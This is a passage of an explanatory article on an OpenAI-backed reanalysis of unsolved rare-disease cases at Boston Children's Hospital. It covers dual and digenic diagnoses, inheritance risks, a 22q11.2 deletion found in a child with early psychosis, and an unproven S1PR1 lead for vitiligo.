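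The second report, *Validation of a hypomorphic variant in CDK13 as the cause of CHDFIDD*, describes a boy who had the typical features of CDK13-related disorder but a recessive form of it. His variant weakened the enzyme without disabling it. To show that the variant mattered, the researchers examined the methyl groups, a type of chemical mark, on his DNA and found the recognisable pattern that CDK13-related disorder leaves.

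The same test might help with the neuromuscular patient. A matching pattern would be good evidence, independent of the patient's symptoms, that the variant disrupts *CDK13*. But it could not show that the disruption caused the muscle weakness, because the patient might also have a separate muscle disorder. OpenAI acknowledges that testing the broader spectrum will take more cases and laboratory work.

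### *LAMA2* and *FOXP1*: two disorders in one patient

The patient with the *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* variants appears to have a dual diagnosis, although OpenAI does not use that term. Each gene is linked to its own well-known disorder, and either disorder can occur without the other.

*LAMA2* encodes part of a protein in the supporting layer around each muscle fibre. Without this protein, fibres are easily damaged and gradually die. The resulting disorder is recessive. In its severe form, babies are weak from birth and most never walk on their own, while people with milder forms may first notice weakness in childhood or adulthood. Some patients have seizures, and brain scans are often abnormal, but intelligence is usually normal.

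*FOXP1* encodes a protein that switches other genes on and off as the brain develops. Variants that damage the gene cause a dominant disorder and are usually *de novo*. Children with the disorder typically have intellectual disability and speak late, and many have autistic traits. They may also have low muscle tone and start walking late.

The two disorders overlap enough for one to hide the other. A doctor who had found only the *FOXP1* variant could attribute a child's late walking to it and never look for a muscle disease. If the doctor had found only the *LAMA2* variants, the brain abnormalities on the scan could seem to explain the developmental delay, and the doctor could miss the *FOXP1* disorder.

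Clinicians had made a similar mistake with a case in Catherine Brownstein's early trial of the model. It was the only case the model seemed to get wrong, but the clinicians had missed the patient's second disorder. "We were wrong," Brownstein told Spichak, who reports that she had been sceptical of the model at first. She told the OpenAI panel that the team knew from this case that the model was ready. She did not name the genes, and no source connects the case with *LAMA2* and *FOXP1*.

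A single case is weak evidence that a model is ready, but it reveals a problem with testing models on solved cases. Evaluators compare a model's answer with the recorded diagnosis, and if that record is incomplete, they can count a correct answer as an error. They also give full marks to a model that finds only the recorded gene, even if it has missed a second disorder.

Second disorders are hard to find because researchers usually reanalyze only unsolved cases and have little reason to examine a patient's data again after a diagnosis. All 376 cases in the main study were still unsolved in the team's records, so the study could not show how many diagnosed patients have a second disorder. Brownstein expects to see more dual diagnoses as researchers get better at working out which variant causes which symptom.

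### *TTN* and *SRPK3*: one disease that needs both genes

With the other pair of genes, the muscle disease appears only when both are damaged. Töpf, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Digenic inheritance involving a muscle-specific protein kinase and the giant titin protein*, identified this disease in 25 families.

The researchers began with *SRPK3*, a gene on the X chromosome that is active mainly in muscle. Males have only one X chromosome, so a damaging variant in the gene leaves them without a working copy. They found such variants in five of 1,170 male patients with neuromuscular disease. Mice lacking the gene also had abnormal muscles, so *SRPK3* looked like the cause. Collaborators helped them find more patients, bringing the total to 31 males and two females.

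The *SRPK3* variants alone did not fully explain the disease, because nine healthy males in seven of the families had the same variants as their affected relatives. The team found that a second gene, *TTN*, was involved by studying two large families in which some members had dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease that stretches and weakens the heart. Those members had a damaging variant in one copy of *TTN*. Relatives with muscle disease had both that variant and the one in *SRPK3*.

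*TTN* encodes titin, the largest known protein, which helps assemble the contracting units of muscle. The researchers found a *TTN* variant in the first patient identified in each of the other families. In 21 of the 25 families (84%), it was a truncating variant, which cuts the protein short. Only about 1% of the general population has one. The rate was about 1 to 3.5% in patients with any of three other genetically confirmed muscular dystrophies, so having a muscle disease does not explain the high rate in these families.

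The healthy relatives are the most persuasive evidence. A patient's brother has a 50% chance of inheriting the *TTN* variant. If *TTN* were irrelevant, the chance that nine brothers with the *SRPK3* variant would all lack the *TTN* variant would be about 1 in 500. The team also compared statistical models, and the data were at least 10 billion times more likely if the disease required both variants than under any other model they tested.

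Töpf and colleagues also looked for healthy men with both variants in a database of 76,702 males. Six had a truncating *SRPK3* variant, and none of the six had a truncating *TTN* variant. This is weak evidence, because if 1% of men carry a truncating *TTN* variant, six randomly chosen men would all lack one about 94% of the time. The six are more useful as further evidence that a person can lose *SRPK3* and stay healthy.

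The team then tested the idea in zebrafish. Fish without working *srpk3* had only slightly disorganised muscle, and fish with one damaged copy of the titin gene looked normal. Fish with both defects had badly disrupted muscle fibres and did not survive to adulthood.

The likely explanation is that damage to *SRPK3* makes a shortage of titin worse. A person with one truncated copy of *TTN* relies on the other for full-length titin. In muscle from three patients with both variants, full-length titin was missing or greatly reduced, while a healthy father with only the *TTN* variant still had it. The mechanism is less certain. The enzyme from *SRPK3* appears to act on RBM20, a protein that helps cells edit the titin message before they make titin. The researchers showed in cultured cells that the enzyme can modify RBM20, but they found no general disturbance of message editing in the fish.

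The usual filters can easily miss the disease. Each variant typically comes from a healthy parent, so neither is *de novo*, and the patient does not have two damaged copies of either gene. A healthy brother with the *SRPK3* variant would seem to rule out that gene, and an analyst might dismiss the *TTN* variant as a common finding. Beggs, the Manton Center's director, co-authored the 2024 paper, so he already knew of the combination. If the *TTN* and *SRPK3* patient was one of the unsolved cases, nobody had yet applied that knowledge to the stored data.

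This case may also fit the study's definition of a diagnosis poorly. The ACMG/AMP rules classify one variant at a time, so an *SRPK3* variant that is harmless without a *TTN* variant is hard to call pathogenic. OpenAI does not explain how the reviewers handled this problem.

### Prognosis and the risk to future children

Doctors have to make two forecasts for a patient with a dual diagnosis. A child with both the *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* disorders may get weaker as the muscle disease progresses while still learning new words. Doctors would not expect treating the muscle disease to improve the child's speech, and a loss of strength would not mean that the *FOXP1* disorder was getting worse.

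Variants in *TTN* and *SRPK3* together cause a single muscle disease with a distinct course. In 30 of the 33 patients whom Töpf and colleagues described, it began in childhood or earlier. Weakness was greatest in the trunk, hips and shoulders, and affected the legs more than the arms. The disease usually progressed slowly, and all but four patients could still walk when doctors last examined them, at an average age of 32. Fourteen had breathing problems, and four of those needed a ventilator at night. Three had dilated cardiomyopathy, which the researchers attributed to the *TTN* variant.

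The risk to future children also differs. OpenAI does not report how either patient inherited the variants, so these calculations assume the typical inheritance pattern for each condition.

If each parent has one damaged copy of *LAMA2*, each passes it on half the time, so their next child has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of the muscle disease. If the *FOXP1* variant was *de novo*, it is unlikely to appear again, but genetic counsellors often put the risk at about 1% because one parent may have some eggs or sperm with the variant. The chance that the next child has both disorders is about 1/4 × 1/100, or 1 in 400. If doctors had found only the *FOXP1* variant, they might have told the parents that the risk of another affected child was about 1%, when the risk of the muscle disease alone was 25%.

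Suppose the mother has the *SRPK3* variant on one of her two X chromosomes, and either parent has a truncating variant in one copy of *TTN*. A son has a one in two chance of inheriting each variant. Because the genes are on different chromosomes, he inherits the variants independently, so the four possible outcomes are equally likely.

| What a son inherits | Chance | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
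| Neither variant | 1 in 4 | Neither condition |
| *SRPK3* variant only | 1 in 4 | No muscle disease |
| *TTN* variant only | 1 in 4 | No muscle disease, but a risk of dilated cardiomyopathy |
| Both variants | 1 in 4 | Muscle disease, and a risk of dilated cardiomyopathy |

If doctors treated *SRPK3* as the sole cause, they would put the risk to each son at one in two, twice the real figure. A prenatal test for *SRPK3* alone would wrongly predict muscle disease in half of the sons who tested positive. It would also miss the sons at risk of heart disease from the *TTN* variant, though five relatives with only that variant had no symptoms at ages 38 to 52.

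Daughters are usually protected because they have a second X chromosome. Each cell in a female shuts down one of the two, normally at random, so many cells still use the working copy of *SRPK3*. The two affected women in the study were sisters who had both variants, an uneven pattern of shutdown and mild disease. Another woman with both variants was healthy at 72, and all her tested cells had shut down the chromosome with the damaged copy.

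A man with this disease gives his sons his Y chromosome instead of his X, so they cannot inherit his *SRPK3* variant. All his daughters inherit it, and half of them also inherit the *TTN* variant. A daughter with both could pass both to a son, so the muscle disease can skip a generation. Someone with the *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* disorders would pass the *FOXP1* variant to half of their children, regardless of the child's sex. Their children would get the *LAMA2* disorder only if the other parent also passed on a damaged copy of that gene.

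### Stav Rones's search for a diagnosis

At the OpenAI event on July 30, 2026, Stav Rones described what this kind of information can mean to a patient. The host introduced him as a Manton Center research participant. Neither he nor the researchers named his condition, although Beggs said it was neuromuscular. Nobody described him as one of the 18 or said the model had helped with his diagnosis. His age doesn't settle whether he is one of them, since ABC News notes that many of the 18 are now adults.

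Rones, a software engineer in Miami, grew up in the Boston area playing baseball and basketball and rowing. As a teenager, when he began to take sport more seriously, he noticed pain and limits on his movement that other young athletes didn't have. He said it took at least three or four years to work out that the problem was neurological and not just physical, and at least another five to recognise that it was genetic. He then had his genome sequenced and eventually learned which rare disease he had. The host said he also received a wrong diagnosis along the way.

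An incorrect diagnosis can be worse than none if it leads a patient to follow the wrong advice. Rones told the OpenAI audience that people who don't know what they have "might do things that are harmful", though he did not discuss how his own misdiagnosis had affected him. Knowing the name of his disease helped him adapt to it and find others who had it.

He called family planning one of the biggest benefits. He said it was important to understand what the disease could mean for his children and how modern technology could help, though he did not say which technology. Couples can often have embryos tested during fertility treatment, or have a test during pregnancy, but the laboratory needs a genetic diagnosis to know which variant to look for.

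Beggs added that the diagnosis had let Rones connect with a company developing a drug specifically for his condition. He contrasted this with the usual care for neuromuscular disease, which is largely supportive, such as surgery to straighten a curved spine. Neither man named the company or said whether Rones had taken the drug or joined a trial.

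## Early psychosis and a missing piece of chromosome 22

The smallest group in the study consisted of 15 children and adolescents with early psychosis. Two of them received a diagnosis, a rate of 13.3% that is very uncertain because the group was so small. People with psychosis may have hallucinations, such as voices that nobody else can hear, or delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. Psychosis usually begins in late adolescence or early adulthood, and doctors call it early-onset when it begins before the age of 18.

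OpenAI describes one of the 15 cases, a child with heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems. The model proposed that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, although the variant table listed no such deletion, and follow-up genome sequencing confirmed the deletion. OpenAI does not explicitly count this case as one of the group's two diagnoses, but it very probably is one, because the deletion is a well-established cause of disease.

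### Why doctors run genetic tests on children with psychosis

Boston Children's Hospital's *Children with psychotic symptoms may merit genetic testing, finds study* describes a boy who began seeing ghosts and aliens when he was six. Voices that seemed to come from the walls and his school's intercom ordered him to harm himself and others. When he was nine, Joseph Gonzalez-Heydrich, a psychiatrist at the hospital, prescribed antipsychotic medication, and the hallucinations stopped. Gonzalez-Heydrich also arranged a chromosomal microarray, which counts how many copies a person has of each stretch of DNA. It showed that the boy was missing one of his two copies of a region on chromosome 16.

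The hospital's researchers then ran the same kind of test on 137 patients with early-onset psychosis, whose symptoms began at an average age of 9.8. Catherine Brownstein led the work with Elise Douard of the Université de Montréal, and they published it in 2022 as *Similar Rates of Deleterious Copy Number Variants in Early-Onset Psychosis*. The team looked for 47 deletions, duplications and disrupted genes that earlier research had linked to neurodevelopmental or psychiatric illness. Eleven patients (8.0%) had one, compared with 3.5% of 5,540 people with autism and 1.6% of 16,504 people from the general population.

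The difference between the psychosis and autism groups is uncertain because about a third of the psychosis patients also had autism. Among the 90 who did not, six had one of these changes. Their difference from the autism group could easily be due to chance, but their difference from the general population held up. The researchers concluded that all children and adolescents with psychosis should have a microarray test, as guidelines already recommended for autism.

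Most of these patients will still not get a genetic diagnosis. In *Children with Early-Onset Psychosis Have Increased Burden of Rare GRIN2A Variants* (2023), Hojlo, Ghebrelul and colleagues studied a smaller group of 34 patients from the same hospital. Seven had rare variants in *GRIN2A*, a gene for part of a receptor that brain cells use to communicate. Under the ACMG/AMP rules, one variant was of uncertain significance and the others appeared benign. These variants may slightly raise the risk of psychosis without being enough to cause it. Such variants could not have counted as diagnoses in the 2026 study.

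A genetic finding can help justify trying psychiatric medication sooner. Doctors sometimes hesitate to diagnose psychosis in a child because of the stigma, but David Glahn, who runs the hospital's early psychosis centre with Gonzalez-Heydrich and Brownstein, warned that psychosis becomes harder to treat the longer it goes untreated. A genetic finding can also relieve parents, whom other people sometimes blame for their child's symptoms.

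### How a deletion shows up in a list of small variants

The variant table listed small differences in the child's DNA and how reliable the signal was for each one. A large deletion has no row of its own in such a table, but it changes the rows for the variants inside it.

A person normally has two copies of chromosome 22, one from each parent. A sequencing machine reads random fragments from both. The number of fragments covering a position is called the read depth. If one copy is missing a segment, the read depth there falls by about half. Each position in that segment also has only one letter, because only one copy is left to read.

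To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose the machine normally reads each position 30 times, 15 times from each copy, and the chromosome the child inherited from the mother is missing a segment containing positions 2, 3 and 4.

| Position | Mother's usual letter | Letter from father | Reads without the deletion | Reads with the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | G | 15 A, 15 G | 15 A, 15 G |
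| 2 | C | T | 15 C, 15 T | 15 T |
| 3 | G | A | 15 G, 15 A | 15 A |
| 4 | T | T | 30 T | 15 T |
| 5 | G | C | 15 G, 15 C | 15 G, 15 C |

Software designed for two copies of every position would record position 2 as T on both. If the mother has C on both of her copies, that result looks impossible, because the child should have inherited a C from her. An analyst with both parents' data can spot the contradiction, but might dismiss it as a sequencing error.

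The lower read depth also makes each result less certain. If a position has two different letters, the chance that 10 reads all show the same one is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. With five reads, it is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 1 in 16. So in a thinly covered part of the genome, losing one copy can make an otherwise acceptable result doubtful.

Read depth varies along the genome for many technical reasons, so a single doubtful result means little, but a run of them on the same stretch of chromosome is more informative. The prompt's warning about variants with too few reads makes sense for judging whether a particular variant is real. But an analyst who deleted all the poor-quality rows would also have deleted the evidence for this child's diagnosis.

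OpenAI does not report how many rows were in the run or what was wrong with them, such as low read depth or contradictions with the parents' data. The run was probably short, because the usual deletion removes only about 50 of the roughly 20,000 human genes (0.25%). If a table of 1,000 to 10,000 variants were spread evenly across the genes, about three to 25 would fall in this region, and fewer in someone with only one copy of it.

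Poor-quality results can also occur in this region without a deletion. Long, nearly identical repeats lie at both ends of the segment and within it, and software often can't tell which repeat a short fragment came from. The run of poor results would therefore have been weak evidence in a patient whose symptoms did not suggest the deletion. But this child had problems in four areas that the deletion commonly affects, which made the deletion a much better explanation than a technical fault.

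Many geneticists would have suspected this deletion from the symptoms alone. The model connected the symptoms with data that analysts normally ignore, which gave the team a reason to sequence the child's genome. But this is one success in a study that did not systematically test for large deletions, so nobody knows how many others the model missed or how often it would suggest one that wasn't there.

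### 22q11.2 deletion syndrome

The name 22q11.2 refers to band 11.2 on the long arm, called q, of chromosome 22. Before researchers found the deletion, specialists described its effects under several names, depending on which features they noticed. The best known is DiGeorge syndrome.

The repeats that the software handles poorly also cause the deletion. When the body makes eggs or sperm, matching chromosomes line up and swap pieces. If two similar repeats misalign, one chromosome can lose everything between them. The same mistake recurs in unrelated families. According to GeneReviews' *22q11.2 Deletion Syndrome*, a reference article for clinicians last revised in May 2025, about 85% of patients are missing the same stretch of roughly 2.5 million DNA letters.

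Older estimates put the frequency of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome at about 1 in 4,000 people. *Updated clinical practice recommendations for managing children with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome* (Óskarsdóttir et al., 2023) gives a newer figure of 1 in 2,148 live births, which makes it the most common syndrome of its kind. At that rate, about 160,000 Americans would have the syndrome if everyone born with it survived, few enough for it to still count as rare under the US definition.

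Some of the seemingly unrelated organs it affects develop close together. *Chromosome 22q11.2 Deletion Syndrome*, a review of the genetics, traces the condition to two pairs of small pouches in the throat of the early embryo. These develop into the thymus, where some immune cells mature, and the parathyroid glands, which control calcium in the blood. The large vessels leaving the heart form nearby. The features vary widely, even between relatives with the same deletion. The table gives figures from GeneReviews.

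| Feature | Share of people with the deletion |
|---|---|
| Immune deficiency | 77% |
| Developmental delay or learning difficulties | 70 to 90% |
| Abnormal palate, including a cleft or weak closure during speech | 67% |
| Heart defect from birth | 64% |
| Underactive parathyroid glands and low calcium | 50% |
| Schizophrenia | 25% of adults |
| Autism | 20% of children |
| Kidney abnormality | 16% |

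The schizophrenia figure, a quarter, compares with just under 1% of people in general. It also agrees with studies of people who have schizophrenia. If 1 in 2,148 people have the deletion and a quarter of them develop schizophrenia, slightly more than 1% of people with schizophrenia should have the deletion. *Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms as antecedents of later psychotic outcomes* reports that studies have found it in about 1 in 100.

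Schizophrenia in people with the deletion usually begins after mid to late adolescence, but milder signs can appear much earlier. *The emergence of psychotic experiences in the early adolescence* (Chawner, Niarchou and colleagues, 2019) followed 75 children with the deletion. At an average age of 9.9, three (4%) had psychotic experiences too mild to count as a disorder. By 12.5, the number had risen to 16 (21%), compared with 3% of their unaffected siblings.

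Of 100 people with the deletion, about 25 will develop schizophrenia, and perhaps one would have developed it anyway. If the deletion causes the extra risk, it accounts for about 24 of the 25 cases. But about 75 never develop schizophrenia, so other genes or experiences must also matter. The 24-in-25 estimate may not apply to every form of psychosis, and the exact psychiatric diagnosis of the child in the study is not public.

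### Why nobody had found the deletion

OpenAI doesn't explain why earlier testing missed the deletion. This is puzzling because GeneReviews reports that the microarrays now in clinical use detect the usual deletion in every patient who has it. Most likely, either the child never had a modern microarray, or one found the deletion but the result never reached the research team.

A child with psychosis might miss out on the test because, as of 2022, no guidelines recommended genetic screening for psychotic disorders. Most patients with the deletion are diagnosed when doctors order a microarray for developmental delay, intellectual disability or autism. A child with milder developmental problems might see a cardiologist, an immunologist and a psychiatrist without any of them ordering one. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues note that doctors often diagnose the syndrome late or not at all, especially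 in patients without serious heart disease. The child in the study had heart problems, but OpenAI does not report how severe they were.

The child may instead have had an older or narrower test. Standard chromosome analysis under a microscope cannot show the deletion. Another test, FISH, uses glowing probes that stick to a chosen piece of DNA, and the commercial probes miss the roughly 5% of patients whose smaller deletions lie outside their target. Many microarrays made before 2004 did not cover the region, but that is unlikely to matter here, because the team's unsolved cases had built up over 10 or 15 years, Beggs told the OpenAI panel.

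Earlier sequencing could also have missed the deletion. Genome sequencing was used as a follow-up, which suggests that the child's original data came from an exome. Hojlo and colleagues had sequenced the exomes of their psychosis patients. Finding large deletions in exome data takes a separate analysis, because read depth is uneven even in healthy people. Brownstein routinely checks for smaller variants before she looks for deletions and duplications.

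If another clinic had already found the deletion, the case would be one of the study's seven rediscoveries. OpenAI does not say which cases those were. The 2022 study makes a rediscovery somewhat more likely, because all 137 of its participants had a microarray. Brownstein's *Investigating the Genetic and Biological Mechanisms That Predispose to Early-Onset Psychotic Illnesses* (2024), a set of webinar slides, reports that the hospital's early psychosis study had enrolled 142 patients by October 2024, so the child could well have been one of the 137. If so, the hospital's own test should have found the deletion. If the child joined later, there may have been no earlier result.

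### What the diagnosis makes possible

The 22q11.2 deletion is one of the few genetic findings that give psychiatrists practical guidance. *Need for psychiatric phenotyping in patients with rare genetic disorders* calls it the leading example. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues drew on more than 1,500 publications and on specialists from nine countries for their recommendations. Few of the publications were randomised trials, so the recommendations rest largely on expert agreement. Boot and colleagues wrote separate recommendations for adults.

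The first checks after a diagnosis include an ultrasound scan of the heart and an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The child in the study already had heart problems, so doctors had probably done at least some of these checks. The diagnosis adds a reason to continue them, because the main artery can widen over time and GeneReviews reports that adults with the deletion have a higher risk of sudden death even if they were born with a normal heart.

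Low calcium, which can cause seizures, is easier to overlook. It is most serious in newborns and often corrects itself, but it can return during illness, puberty or pregnancy. In one study, 80% of adults with the deletion had low calcium at some point. GeneReviews recommends a blood test every five years through childhood and every one or two years after that, while Óskarsdóttir and colleagues recommend testing every one or two years throughout childhood. Alcohol and fizzy drinks may make low calcium worse.

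Doctors measure the immune cells that depend on the thymus and check whether the patient has responded to vaccines. Infants with abnormal results should not have live vaccines, such as the one for measles, mumps and rubella. By school age, few children need active treatment for the immune problem. For an older child who has had many infections, the result may be more useful for explaining those infections than for changing treatment.

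No antipsychotic targets the deletion, and psychiatrists generally use the same medicines as for other patients. The diagnosis mainly affects how they monitor these patients. Low calcium and some antipsychotics both delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. Together they could cause a dangerous heart rhythm, so Óskarsdóttir and colleagues recommend regular ECGs for patients who take psychiatric drugs or have low calcium. Clozapine, which psychiatrists use when other antipsychotics fail, can trigger seizures and reduce the number of white blood cells, and people with the deletion are already prone to both problems. GeneReviews adds that caffeine may worsen their anxiety.

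An early diagnosis also lets doctors watch for the first signs of psychosis, but this child's diagnosis came too late for that. Early diagnosis could still help a sibling who has the deletion. About 10% of patients with the usual deletion inherited it from a parent, whose features may have been too mild for anyone to notice. A parent with the deletion has a 50% chance of passing it to each child, so before anyone tests the parents, the chance that a sibling has it is about 10% × 50%, or 5%.

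Testing the parents gives a much better estimate. If one of them has the deletion, each sibling has a 50% chance of having it, and that parent also needs heart and calcium checks. If neither parent has it, the chance is very small. If the child has one of the smaller deletions within the region, the estimate for a sibling before testing the parents would be about 30%, because about 60% of those deletions come from a parent. OpenAI does not report the size of this child's deletion or whether the parents were tested for it.

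No one has published what happened to this child after the diagnosis, including whether the child's medication changed, whether doctors found low calcium, or whether any relatives turned out to have the deletion.

### The second diagnosis

The other diagnosis in the early psychosis group met the study's three criteria, but OpenAI does not name the gene or condition or describe the patient. No other details about the diagnosis are public.

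Two of the Boston group's earlier patients show what such a diagnosis could look like. Brownstein describes a boy who believed that two small boys in his head were telling him to hurt himself and others. He had a *de novo* variant in *ATP1A3*, a gene that helps nerve cells maintain their electrical charge. Another boy, who became paranoid and began hallucinating at nine, had a *de novo* variant in *TRRAP*, which helps control the activity of other genes. The group had found both variants before the 2026 study, so neither boy is likely to be the unnamed patient.

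Brownstein's slides also list *FOXP1* among the genes the early psychosis researchers were studying, so the patient with variants in *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* could conceivably have belonged to this group. However, OpenAI's description of the case does not mention psychosis.

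## The ten neurodevelopmental diagnoses and an unproved lead on vitiligo

Ten of the 18 diagnoses came from the neurodevelopmental group of 100 patients. OpenAI's summary, the paper's abstract and the researchers' public interviews do not name the gene or condition for any of the ten. The patient with variants in *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* may be one of them, but no source confirms it. The ten patients' ages, symptoms and treatment are not public either.

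Some of the ten diagnoses may not have been new to the patients' own doctors. The abstract, which HIFA's moderator posted on the HIFA forum, calls them "new local diagnoses", and seven of the study's 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries. At least three of the ten were therefore new to everyone.

### Why single-gene causes are common in this group

Neurodevelopmental conditions begin while the brain is developing and affect how a child learns, moves, speaks or behaves. They include intellectual disability, autism and delays in walking or talking, and many affected children also have epilepsy. Some cases have non-genetic causes, such as an infection during pregnancy. In others, many common genetic variants each add slightly to the risk. Damage to a single gene is a more likely cause when a child's delays are severe or occur with seizures or malformed organs.

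Brain development depends on many genes, and geneticists have linked well over 1,000 of them to neurodevelopmental conditions. Severely affected people seldom have children, so the most harmful dominant variants usually arise *de novo* rather than being inherited. A child typically has about 70 *de novo* variants across the genome, but only about one in the parts that code for proteins. An analyst with exomes from the child and both parents may therefore have just one or two *de novo* candidates to consider.

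Sudden deaths have a wider range of possible causes, many of them not genetic, so the yield of only 1% there is unsurprising. The neuromuscular group is harder to compare because many neuromuscular diseases also come from a single gene, and the gap between yields of 10% and 6.6% could easily be due to chance. The study also did not systematically look for repeat expansions or large deletions, which cause several common muscle diseases.

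Reanalysis could also find likely causes for about 10% of unsolved patients before o3 Deep Research existed. *Diagnostic utility of exome sequencing followed by research reanalysis* describes 102 patients with brain malformations, 37 of whom got a diagnosis from clinical exome sequencing. Researchers then reanalysed the unsolved patients' data, adding the parents' DNA where they could, and found likely causes for seven of the remaining 65, or 11%.

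Two of those seven patients had only variants of uncertain significance, which the specialists accepted because they fitted the patients. The Boston team's definition would have excluded both, leaving five of 65, or about 8%. The comparison is still rough because the parents' DNA was new information for these specialists, while the Boston team mostly had it already.

### Variants that later research explained

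In the simplest of the 18 diagnoses, the patient had a harmful variant in a gene that researchers linked to the patient's features only after the case first arrived. Brownstein told the OpenAI panel that once the link was known, the diagnosis was "a no-brainer". She did not say how many of the 18 were like this or which groups they came from.

Typically, another team describes several unrelated children with damage to the same gene and similar symptoms, and an analyst can then check whether the patient resembles them. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI told NBC News that the crucial paper might not appear until a year after a case first came in.

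*Supplemental CaseReports* (2024), from a separate long-read sequencing study, describes a child for whom the wait was even shorter. The child's genome sequencing in 2017 gave no result. Later that year, researchers linked intellectual disability to damage in the gene *CSNK2B*, and the child has a variant that cuts this gene's protein short. But the child inherited the variant from the father, so reviewers would also need to know whether he had any of the same features before they could tell if it explained the child's condition.

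New evidence can also change how researchers classify a variant in a gene already linked to disease. Another child in that study had a variant that affects only one version of a gene's message. After the first analysis, a reference catalogue recognised that version, and two other groups reported the variant to ClinVar as pathogenic. The researchers then classified it as pathogenic too. The child's seizures, low muscle tone and delayed speech matched the disorder already linked to the gene.

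Manton Center researchers have helped discover such links. They led one paper that connected *EIF4A2* with intellectual disability, low muscle tone and epilepsy, and another that connected *CLCN3* with a range of neurodevelopmental disorders. To find enough patients, they often use Matchmaker Exchange, a network that helps researchers with a single puzzling case find others with variants in the same gene. No source connects either gene with the ten patients in the 2026 study.

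### The patient with the *S1PR1* deletion

The *S1PR1* patient was in the neurodevelopmental group but was not among the ten who received a diagnosis. Brownstein recalled the case as about number 151 of some 3,100. It was very old, and the team had examined it several times without success.

The patient had vitiligo, which causes white patches on the skin. The patient also had transposition of the great vessels, a heart defect in which the two main arteries leaving the heart are switched, and pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. None of these is neurodevelopmental, and neither Brownstein nor OpenAI describes the problem that put the patient in this group. Even if the *S1PR1* deletion caused the vitiligo, the patient's developmental condition might remain unexplained.

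The deletion removes 33 DNA letters from the gene, and so 11 amino acids from the protein. Because 33 is a multiple of three, the cell can still read the rest of the gene correctly, unlike with Kyra Benton's frameshift. JoGo's *Pfam Domain Viewer*, a protein database, lists the normal length as 382 amino acids, so about 3% of the protein is missing.

The effect of losing these 11 amino acids, 3% of the protein, depends on their location, which OpenAI does not report. The protein is a receptor that crosses the cell's outer membrane seven times, and each crossing takes roughly 20 to 30 amino acids. Losing 11 from one crossing could keep the receptor from folding properly or reaching the cell surface, while losing 11 from the tail inside the cell might leave it working but harder to switch off.

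### How a changed receptor might cause white patches

The receptor responds to S1P, a fatty molecule that is plentiful in blood and lymph but scarce in most tissues. This difference helps T cells, a type of immune cell, leave tissues and return to the circulation, because T cells with working receptors move towards higher levels of S1P. A T cell that removes the receptors from its surface tends to stay in the tissue.

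In vitiligo, T cells kill melanocytes, the cells that make the skin's pigment. Some of these T cells remain in the skin, which helps explain why patches often return in the same places after treatment. OpenAI reports that the model combined evidence that the deletion could reduce pigment production with evidence that it could help immune cells persist in the skin.

The immune effect is the more convincing of the two. If the deletion weakens the receptor, T cells might stay in the skin longer and kill more melanocytes. But T cells also need the receptor to leave the lymph nodes, so if it is badly weakened, many of them might never reach the skin. Fingolimod, a drug for multiple sclerosis, works largely by trapping T cells in lymph nodes this way.

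Lower pigment production is a weaker explanation, since vitiligo patches are white mainly because melanocytes have died. It may also require stronger signalling from the receptor, whereas weaker signalling would keep T cells in the skin. Adding S1P to cultured mouse pigment cells made them produce less pigment, so if S1P acts through this receptor, stronger signalling would reduce pigment. The deletion could conceivably strengthen some of the receptor's signals and weaken others, but it would take experiments to find out.

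The hypothesis that OpenAI describes about the deletion covers only the patient's vitiligo, not the heart and lung problems. *S1PR1* also matters in blood vessels. Del Gaudio, Nitzsche and colleagues report in *Mapping S1PR1 Engagement and Ligand Dependence in the Vascular Network* that mice without the receptor in their vessel linings have leaky vessels and high blood pressure, but these are not the same as pulmonary hypertension or transposed arteries. The patient's pulmonary hypertension may not need a separate genetic cause, since transposition can lead to it.

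### The earlier literature

Brownstein told the panel that her first reaction to the model's suggestion was "What? No," but she then looked at the evidence. The model had found a paper from about 2000 that recommended seriously considering *S1PR1* as a factor in vitiligo, and several others that helped piece together a pathway. Neither she nor OpenAI has publicly identified the paper. The paper probably used the gene's earlier name, *EDG1* (listed as a previous symbol on GeneBe's *S1PR1* page), so a search for the current name alone could have missed it.

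She said human researchers feel they have done a great job when they reach page four of the results on PubMed, a database of medical papers, while the model's search went to page 30. At PubMed's default of 10 results per page, that is about 300 papers instead of 40. This lead seems to have rested on a paper that was already old when the team first looked at the case, whereas the simple diagnoses had to wait for new research.

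Searching that far also makes coincidences more likely. A variant table can include 500 to 1,000 genes, and a model that looks for any link between those genes and a patient's symptoms will probably find some coincidental ones. Vitiligo is also common, affecting 0.5 to 2% of people worldwide according to a summary compiled by the Monarch Initiative (2026), a project that combines data on genes and diseases. At that rate, a group of 100 would include about one person with vitiligo by chance, though perhaps fewer if most were children.

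According to the same summary, vitiligo has many contributing causes, and more than 50 places in the genome affect the risk. The deletion might therefore add to this patient's risk without being enough to cause the disease.

### What would establish the link

*GPT Rosalind testing vitiligo ideas before they eat years of your life*, an article from the vitiligo research foundation VRF, suggests asking of any target that AI proposes, "What is the cheapest serious experiment that could falsify this idea?" For *S1PR1*, researchers could first check the parents' DNA and population databases. The case for *S1PR1* becomes much weaker if a parent without vitiligo has the deletion, or if it is fairly common in healthy people. A *de novo* deletion would make the case stronger. OpenAI does not report whether the patient inherited the deletion.

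A blood count would also help show whether the deletion severely weakens the receptor. If it does, T cells should have trouble leaving the lymph nodes, and the patient may have unusually few in the blood. A normal count would make a severe effect less likely, although the patient's other copy of the gene might keep the count normal.

Researchers could put the normal and shortened receptors into cells and compare how many reach the surface, how well they bind S1P and which signals they send. They could then test whether the patient's own T cells move towards S1P. If these experiments showed a fault, researchers could breed mice with the same deletion and see whether the animals lost melanocytes. If they did, restoring the normal receptor should prevent the loss.

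These experiments could show that the deletion damages the receptor and that the damage can cause pigment loss. To show that it does so in people, researchers would need more patients. Suppose they found 10 unrelated people with equally damaging *S1PR1* variants, and three had vitiligo. If 1% of people have vitiligo, the probability of at least three cases among the 10 by chance would be about 1 in 9,000. This calculation works only if the researchers did not choose people because they had vitiligo, which would itself raise the rate.

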